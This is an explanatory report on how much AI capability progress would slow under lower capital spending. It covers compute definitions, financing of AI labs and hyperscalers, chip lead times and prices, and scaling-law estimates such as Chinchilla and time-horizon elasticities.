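# How Much AI Progress Depends on the Level of Capital Spending

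## The question and the quantities it needs

AI progress depends on capital spending to the extent that it would slow if companies spent less on computing hardware. Developers build modern AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and in recent years the amount of calculation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The dependence is easiest to state as a delay, meaning how much later a capability would arrive if spending on AI computing were lower by a given amount for a given time. An estimate must specify the capability, the size of the cut and its duration. Duration matters because a 30 per cent cut for one year would have a different effect from a permanent one. The choice of capability matters because a shortfall that barely delays one expected in six months may delay one expected in 2032 by years.

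Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it. Their revenue is growing fast. OpenAI's, for example, tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

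Investors cover the difference because they expect rapid progress, which is why the size of the delay matters. Expectations of progress raise investment, which pays for chips that contribute to that progress. This loop can also run in reverse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that draws on experts from more than 30 countries, that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue, and that growth in training computation would then slow substantially. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are also likely to fund the expansion in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns at each step. If disappointed investors cut funding, progress will slow if it depends strongly on investment, but will otherwise continue largely intact.

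### Compute, efficiency and capability

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. "Compute" is common shorthand for both computation and the hardware that performs it.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 units of computation a year. It uses 10 units to train the model it releases (training compute) and 50 on research runs that never become a released model, such as small trials of new ideas, comparisons and failed runs (experimental compute). The remaining 40 units run models it has already trained (inference compute). Of these, 35 serve customers and 5 run AI agents that write code and do research for the laboratory itself. R&D compute is everything that goes into making better models, here 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 units.

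*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this definition. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) counts only training and experiments, which would give 60. The gap between the two definitions used to be small but is widening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

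Better models can come from better training recipes as well as from more spending on chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a capability took 10 units of compute last year and a better recipe reaches it with 5 this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The name is slightly misleading because the recipe includes the training data, and better data may account for most of the gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory doubles its efficiency and also trains with 20 units instead of 10, its effective compute quadruples, and it can build a model that would have needed 40 units with the old recipe.

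Saying when a capability arrives also requires a way to measure capability, and three measures recur in this literature. The oldest is pretraining loss. A language model first learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a large amount of text, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of one half. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The measure is smooth and precise, which makes it useful for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate algorithmic efficiency, noting that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But loss leaves out everything developers do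 to a model after pretraining, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing part of recent gains to that later work.

Time horizon is closer to practical use. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because a higher success rate is harder to reach. From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months. That figure may understate the present pace, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics.

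The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that

benchmark score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark therefore scores 50 per cent on it. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare two models that nobody ever tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains. For a sense of scale, Claude Opus 4.8 stands one point above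 Claude Opus 4.7.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), so the measures track something in common. None of them has equal-sized units, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability resembles a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Stating the answer as a delay avoids part of this problem, because a delay requires only the date on which models pass a given mark, however unevenly the marks are spaced. But passing a mark on a benchmark still may not mean much outside it.

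Elasticity connects these quantities by measuring the percentage change in an outcome caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute is about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Because other inputs are held fixed, this figure describes a laboratory that trains a larger model by the same recipe.

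### From money to capability

Predicting a date from a budget requires four estimates. One converts dollars into chips, and depends on prices, how quickly chips improve, and how long older chips stay in use. Because companies keep using older chips, halving their purchases for a year doesn't halve the number of working chips.

Another quantity is the share of AI computing power (compute) that goes to R&D. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and the laboratories that develop those models also use compute to serve customers. A laboratory short of money could protect its research by cutting the compute it uses for customers, or do the reverse to keep its revenue. The same cut in spending can therefore reduce research by quite different amounts.

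R&D compute then affects capability by two routes, and Whitfill and colleagues give each an equation. Write T for training compute, E for experimental compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and Y for time horizon:

Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the upper equation, time horizon depends on effective compute. The lower equation describes how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. That speed rises with experimental compute, more steeply if λ is large, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When a laboratory loses compute, T falls immediately. A does not fall, because the methods already discovered are still known, but it grows more slowly and gets further behind its old path every month. An estimate that uses only the upper equation will miss this slower loss. The lower equation leaves out the work of researchers, human or artificial, so it gives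 compute the largest possible role in discovery.

Elasticities multiply along such a chain. For example, with invented numbers, if one per cent less spending means 0.8 per cent less R&D compute, and one per cent less R&D compute shortens the time horizon by 0.5 per cent, then one per cent less spending shortens the horizon by 0.4 per cent. Uncertainty also compounds. If the first elasticity could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, their product could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.6. Accounting for the feedback from capability to spending would require a further elasticity, that of laboratories' budgets with respect to capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, and they list credible estimates of how financing responds to capability among the data they still want.

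### Accounting share and counterfactual effect

Much of the evidence about compute comes from dividing past progress among its causes. Suppose that in some period training compute grew fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grew twelvefold, and on a logarithmic scale compute supplied 56 per cent of the increase and efficiency 44 per cent. These are accounting shares, which alone cannot support the counterfactual claim that 44 per cent of the progress would have happened if compute had stood still.

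Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise frontier capability by around 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with an actual rise of about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. This suggests that more than half of progress would continue if compute stopped growing, but the estimate holds only training compute fixed and comes from years in which experimental compute was also growing. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

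Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme formula that shows how badly the inference can fail. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T both grow from 1 to 10, capability rises from 1 to 100, and an accountant would give compute and algorithms half the credit each. But if A grows tenfold while T stays at 1, capability stays at 1, because the better algorithms need larger training runs to have any effect. The accounting share of an indispensable input can be smaller still. Suppose capability equals min(A, T³) × T, both inputs again start at 1, and T grows tenfold while A grows a thousandfold. Compute then receives only a quarter of the credit, yet capability would not have risen without its growth.

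Nobody proposes these formulas as literal descriptions, but there is evidence for the mechanism. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, and much of the rest appeared only in larger runs. There are also reasons to think the counterfactual effect is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were able to do large runs. With fewer chips, they might have looked for different methods. Epoch AI also observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The size of the effect is hard to determine from the historical record because compute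 and methods improved together for most of it.

### A lower level and slower growth

"Less spending" can mean that spending drops and then grows as fast as before, or that it keeps rising but more slowly. The resulting delays can differ greatly. Suppose compute doubles every year, methods never change, and each milestone arrives when compute reaches a fixed multiple of today's level. If compute halves overnight and then resumes doubling every year, every milestone arrives one year late. If there is no initial drop but compute doubles only every two years, each milestone takes twice as long to reach, so one that was ten years away arrives ten years late.

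| Compute the milestone needs | Arrival on the original trend | Arrival after a one-off halving | Arrival at half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | year 1 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 4 times | year 2 | year 3 | year 4 |
| 16 times | year 4 | year 5 | year 8 |
| 256 times | year 8 | year 9 | year 16 |

The one-off halving delays every milestone by a year, because it leaves compute exactly one doubling behind. Halving the growth rate delays a milestone by as many years as it was originally away. The delay therefore depends on how long the slower growth lasts. If growth runs at half its rate for two years and then recovers, compute ends up one doubling behind and stays there, so every later milestone arrives one year late.

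How far a lower level of spending delays AI progress depends on how quickly computing capacity doubles. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On that trend, a lasting halving of new capacity would put it nine months behind. A laboratory would keep the models it had already built, but their successors would take longer. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats effective compute as a stock that accumulates over time, and a budget cut as a reduction in the flow that adds to it.

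These delays also depend on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, as compute does, effective compute doubles twice a year. If efficiency keeps that pace regardless of compute, a one-off halving of compute delays progress by six months instead of twelve, and halving the growth rate of compute delays a milestone nine years away by three years. If efficiency instead slows in proportion to compute, as it eventually does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate delays the same milestone by nine years.

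## Converting a change in spending into a change in compute

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The industry calls these companies, and often Oracle, hyperscalers. They own much of the world's AI hardware, and the laboratories that develop the best-known models rent much of their hardware from them. A change in spending therefore passes through several companies before it affects how much research anyone can do.

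### What the money buys

Chips are the largest item of capital spending. Google put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 per cent went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Chips were also the larger item in one of Anthropic's projects. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that lenders had committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while developers had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for them. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply to computers. Per gigawatt, the chips needed roughly three times as much borrowing as the buildings. A complete one-gigawatt campus costs $40–50 billion to build, or $10–15 billion a year to rent on a long contract,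 according to *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a forum discussion of AI companies' finances.

The split matters because a company can cut one part before the other. If Google's infrastructure budget fell by a fifth and it took the whole cut from new buildings, it could still buy as many chips as before and put them in buildings it had already paid for, until those were full.

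### Who pays

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the construction with cash from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and cloud services, but that cash is running short. Capital spending at the five largest has grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while cash from operations has grown about 23 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter, and Fitzgerald's figures for that quarter fit the projection fairly well. Free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Over the preceding 12 months it totalled $62 billion for the four companies together, down from $209 billion a year earlier. All of them remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its working life, but they increasingly need outside money to keep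 expanding. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

The laboratories differ considerably in how much they depend on sales and how much on investors. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, so its sales more than covered its computing costs. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors on the two companies' accounts.

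Even a laboratory that can cover this year's costs from sales needs investors to fund next year's expansion. Companies set up for the purpose borrowed $71 billion in two months to buy chips for Anthropic, according to Forkast. In the $34.5 billion transaction that Epoch AI examined, the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest portion backed by Broadcom but wanted 8.5 per cent on the portion without that backing, which is also repaid last.

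Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories. In May, an article in The Information, a technology news site, introduced a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies and argued that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because a borrower backed by Broadcom gets loan terms that a small cloud company may not.

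These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. When Anthropic pays Google for computing, the payment is a cost to Anthropic and a return on chips that Google has already bought. A loss of confidence would also spread through these payments. If investors stopped funding laboratories, the laboratories would rent less computing, and the hyperscalers would have less reason to build, even with their own cash.

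### How much reaches frontier research

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes three months. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 600,000 to 700,000. Together these three had 20 to 30 per cent of the working total. The laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps only another 15 per cent, because their parent companies also need chips for recommendation systems and, in Google's case, for cloud customers.

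The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. The figures for Google and Meta depend on a rough assumption that each laboratory gets about half of its parent's chips.

Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that about 80 per cent of its spending on compute went to research and development. If OpenAI divided its compute in the same way, research at the two companies would have used only 12 to 16 per cent of the world's total. A fall in worldwide spending could therefore leave frontier research untouched if other users absorbed it. If the world's stock of chips ended up 30 per cent smaller than expected, two laboratories that had expected a 20 per cent share could keep to their plans by taking 29 per cent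 instead. One such transfer came in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

The leading laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that together start with 20 per cent of the stock and keep up those rates reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that, fourfold growth would require worldwide capital spending to more than double every year. The same cut in world spending would therefore hurt frontier research more in 2030 than in 2026, because the laboratories would have less room to offset it by increasing their share.

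### Purchases and the installed stock

Capital spending pays for new chips, but research runs on all the chips still working. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that purchases keep growing at that rate, that no chips retire, and that this year's purchases come to 100 units. Last year's were 40, those of the year before 16, and so on back, which gives a stock of 100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167 units at the end of this year. If companies buy only 50 units this year, the stock is 117, or 30 per cent below its path. On the original path the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, so the delay is

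ln(167/117) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.39 years,

or a little under five months. What happens next depends on whether purchases return to their old path or grow at the old rate from the lower level.

| End of | Stock on the original path | Stock if purchases return to the old path | Stock if purchases grow from the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the cut | 167 | 117 (5 months late) | 117 (5 months late) |
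| The next year | 417 | 367 (2 months late) | 242 (7 months late) |
| The year after | 1,042 | 992 (under 1 month late) | 554 (8 months late) |

If spending fully recovers, the missing 50 units soon become trivial compared with new purchases. Without a full recovery, the delay grows towards nine months, which is how long purchases take to double.

Retiring old chips barely changes this at present growth rates, because they make up so little of the stock. If every chip stopped working after three years, the halving would leave the stock 32 per cent below its path instead of 30. The stock would fall by much less if growth were slower. If purchases were constant and chips lasted six years, halving one year's purchases would reduce the stock by only 8 per cent.

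A 50 per cent shortfall in purchases of compute could result from spending that merely stops rising. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically given about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Combined with a 70 per cent rise in spending, this implies that purchases grow 2.2-fold, somewhat less than the measured 2.5-fold. If spending stayed flat for a year, purchases would still rise by 30 per cent, but they would be 40 to 50 per cent below their previous path. The total stock of compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

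Financial analysts already expect spending growth to slow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Anyone estimating a delay has to specify whether they measure it from the recent trend or from a forecast like this one, which already includes a slowdown.

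### Why extra money has less effect than missing money

Extra money cannot quickly produce chips that nobody has planned to make. Laboratories once needed only to rent existing machines. As their projects grew, they had to order chips, and later to wait for new buildings. The largest plans would need new chip factories (fabs). In its study of lead times, Epoch AI estimates the wait at each scale as follows.

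| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Constructing a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Constructing a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Refitting an existing fab with better equipment | $30 billion | 2 |
| Adding an entirely new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

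Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of lead time. When Epoch AI estimated this effect, OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, and a simple extrapolation suggested it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for lead times moved the date to about 2035.

The waiting times are uncertain. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when one to two years would have been typical, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Fab upgrades are harder to speed up, because the specialised equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and must then be installed and tested. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that he expects memory chips to run short before electricity does and thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts of power a year. If Patel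 is right, extra money for power stations would add little compute in the next few years. Delays already affect companies with plenty of money. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

When the supply of chips is fixed, additional spending mostly raises prices. If laboratories offered 30 per cent more for the same chips, they could end up paying 30 per cent more for the same computing. When demand falls, rents fall too, because owners would rather rent out their chips cheaply than leave them idle, as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. If a laboratory cut its rental budget by 30 per cent while rents fell by 20 per cent, it would lose only 12.5 per cent of its compute (0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875).

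Contracts also delay the effect of a shortfall. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, though the total also covers energy and other supplies. In Anthropic's chip financing, lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. New hardware would keep arriving for some time after investors lost interest. But chipmakers that cannot sell their output will eventually make less, and if new fabs aren't ordered, there will be less manufacturing capacity four or five years later than there would have been.

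### Compute prices in 2026

Compute was scarce for most of 2026, and some of the year's extra spending evidently went on higher prices. Axios reported that Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October.

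Rents for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. The figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply.

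SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new capacity rather than weaker demand. Laboratories and hyperscalers had contracted for nearly all new chips for up to five years, leaving few for shorter rentals. Then several suppliers entered the short-term rental market at once. Nvidia's partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules freed about 300 megawatts intended for foreign customers.

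Elon Musk replied that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply, and that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips had become cheaper. Musk has an interest in the matter, since he runs SpaceX, which rents out chips, but there is some evidence that the market is divided by cluster size. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a brief from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that SpaceX cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large quantities. Much of that cut therefore removed a premium that small customers had been paying.

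For frontier research, which chips become cheap matters as much as the average price. Small clusters are enough to serve customers and run modest experiments, but the largest training runs need many thousands of chips with fast connections between them. A glut confined to small clusters would help new companies more than the leading ones.

### What a laboratory would cut first

One common argument implies that a funding shortfall would do little harm to the laboratories, because they can cut research spending at short notice, whereas data centre owners have already paid for their facilities and need years of rent to recover the cost. On this view, the owners would take the losses, compute would become cheap, and laboratories could continue their research at lower cost.

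Anthropic's accounts support part of this. The company spends about four times as much on computing for research as on computing for customers, and research brings in no immediate revenue, so it is the obvious place to cut. But much of the computing bill is hard to reduce. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and to as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little, and many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. It can let older contracts lapse, and SemiAnalysis reports that it will not renew a rental of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX is offering those chips to new tenants at about 23 per cent below the going rate. Such lower rents help a laboratory that is signing a new contract, but not one whose existing contracts fix the price for five years.

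The effect on research depends on why money is short. If investors withdraw while customers still want more, a laboratory can move chips from research to serving customers. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, 80 for research and 20 for customers, and has to give up 20. If it protects its customers, research falls from 80 to 60, so a 20 per cent cut in total compute reduces research compute by 25 per cent. If it also moves 20 units to customers to raise revenue, research falls to 40, half its original level. A laboratory that began with only 40 units for research would lose half of them just by protecting its customers from the same 20-unit cut.

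If the customers leave first, research compute may rise for a while as revenue falls. The laboratory still has to pay for chips that no customer is using, so it may as well use them for experiments until it can no longer meet its commitments.

A laboratory that can raise money may also choose to protect its research. Musk has said that SpaceX wants to rent outside chips to run its Grok models for users, so that all the Colossus 2 capacity it has not rented to others can go to training. SpaceX is expanding, so this is weak evidence about what it would do in a crisis, but it shows that a company can separate training from serving users.

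## Measuring what extra compute buys and what it costs

A laboratory that loses part of its training compute will train a weaker model than it planned. To estimate how much weaker, researchers need to know how capability changes with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They first estimated this for pretraining loss, and later for time horizons and benchmark scores.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

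Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the pretraining loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the text. The formula assumes that developers have plenty of text and choose the best model size for each amount of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero, although the formula has it falling towards zero as compute grows.

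Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and separated two ways of using compute:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E and the other constants by fitting the formula to results from more than 400 models, and obtained E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a compute budget fixes the product of N and D, and the developer chooses how to split the budget between model size and training text.

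Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, a model four times as large trained on 300 billion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, a gain in algorithmic efficiency that came from dividing the same compute better.

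Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. If developers divide every budget in the best way, ten times the compute removes 34 per cent of the loss above the floor, compared with 30 per cent on the original values. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute on the corrected values and about 90 times on the original ones.

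The corrected formula gives these losses for models that divide their compute optimally:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 2.141 | |
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

At the scale of the early experiments, the two laws nearly agree. Between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, total loss under the corrected formula falls by 10 to 13 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, close to Kaplan's 11 per cent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds that nearly all of them get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. The laws diverge at larger scales, where the floor makes up most of the loss.

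Most of the table is extrapolation, since Hoffmann's experiments with fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. A developer that fits a curve to its own training recipe can predict more accurately. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

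### Logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 then adds as much capability as going from 10 to 100, although the first step takes only 9 extra units and the second takes 90.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes a constant fraction of the loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. With an exponent as small as 0.05, the reductions shrink so slowly that the curve looks much like a logarithm over a few tenfold increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, in practice, large multiples of compute may produce only modest reductions in loss.

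A modest reduction in loss can produce a large gain in ability. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that fails on 0.2 per cent of steps completes the task 14 per cent of the time, while one that fails on 0.1 per cent completes it 37 per cent of the time. Estimating the value of extra compute therefore requires measuring directly what models can do.

### The Llama and Qwen test

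Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of models in several sizes. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods for every size, so comparing small models with large ones shows the effect of compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a time horizon for each model. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted lines to 30 data points, with the logarithm of time horizon plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own intercept, but all the lines shared one slope.

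That slope is the elasticity of about 0.454 that produces the 37 per cent gain in horizon from doubling compute. Ten times the compute gives 10^0.454 ≈ 2.8 times the horizon. Doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454) ≈ 4.6 times the compute. If a laboratory short of money made a training run 30 per cent smaller than planned, the horizon would fall by 15 per cent, for example from ten hours to eight and a half. Halving the run would cut it by 27 per cent.

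The single slope explains most of the variation left after allowing for different starting levels (R² = 0.906), but the largest models fall somewhat below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained its models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so although the largest used about 50 times the compute of the smallest, only the model-size term in Hoffmann's formula improved. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, which raised R² to 0.949.

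Some flattening remained. A curve whose elasticity declines as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and lengthens the forecast delays. If the elasticity fell to 0.3, doubling the horizon would take ten times the compute instead of 4.6 times. They call their evidence broadly consistent with a constant elasticity but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute within three generations of Llama models, and separately how time horizon rises with capability. Multiplying the two slopes gives elasticities of 0.66 for the first generation, 0.74 for LLaMA 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 figure agrees well with the earlier estimate of 0.454, but the two estimates rest partly on the same models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of Llama 3.1's low slope because they could not explain it. At LLaMA 2's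 elasticity, doubling the time horizon would take only 2.6 times the compute. A range of 0.44 to 0.74 therefore describes the evidence better than a single value. All these models predate the wide use of extended reasoning, so the range may not hold for current ones.

### The response of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in training compute (a factor of about 2.72), or 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 for a tenfold increase. If methods stayed the same, gaining the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 would take about 22 times the compute, and gaining a single point would take 17 per cent more.

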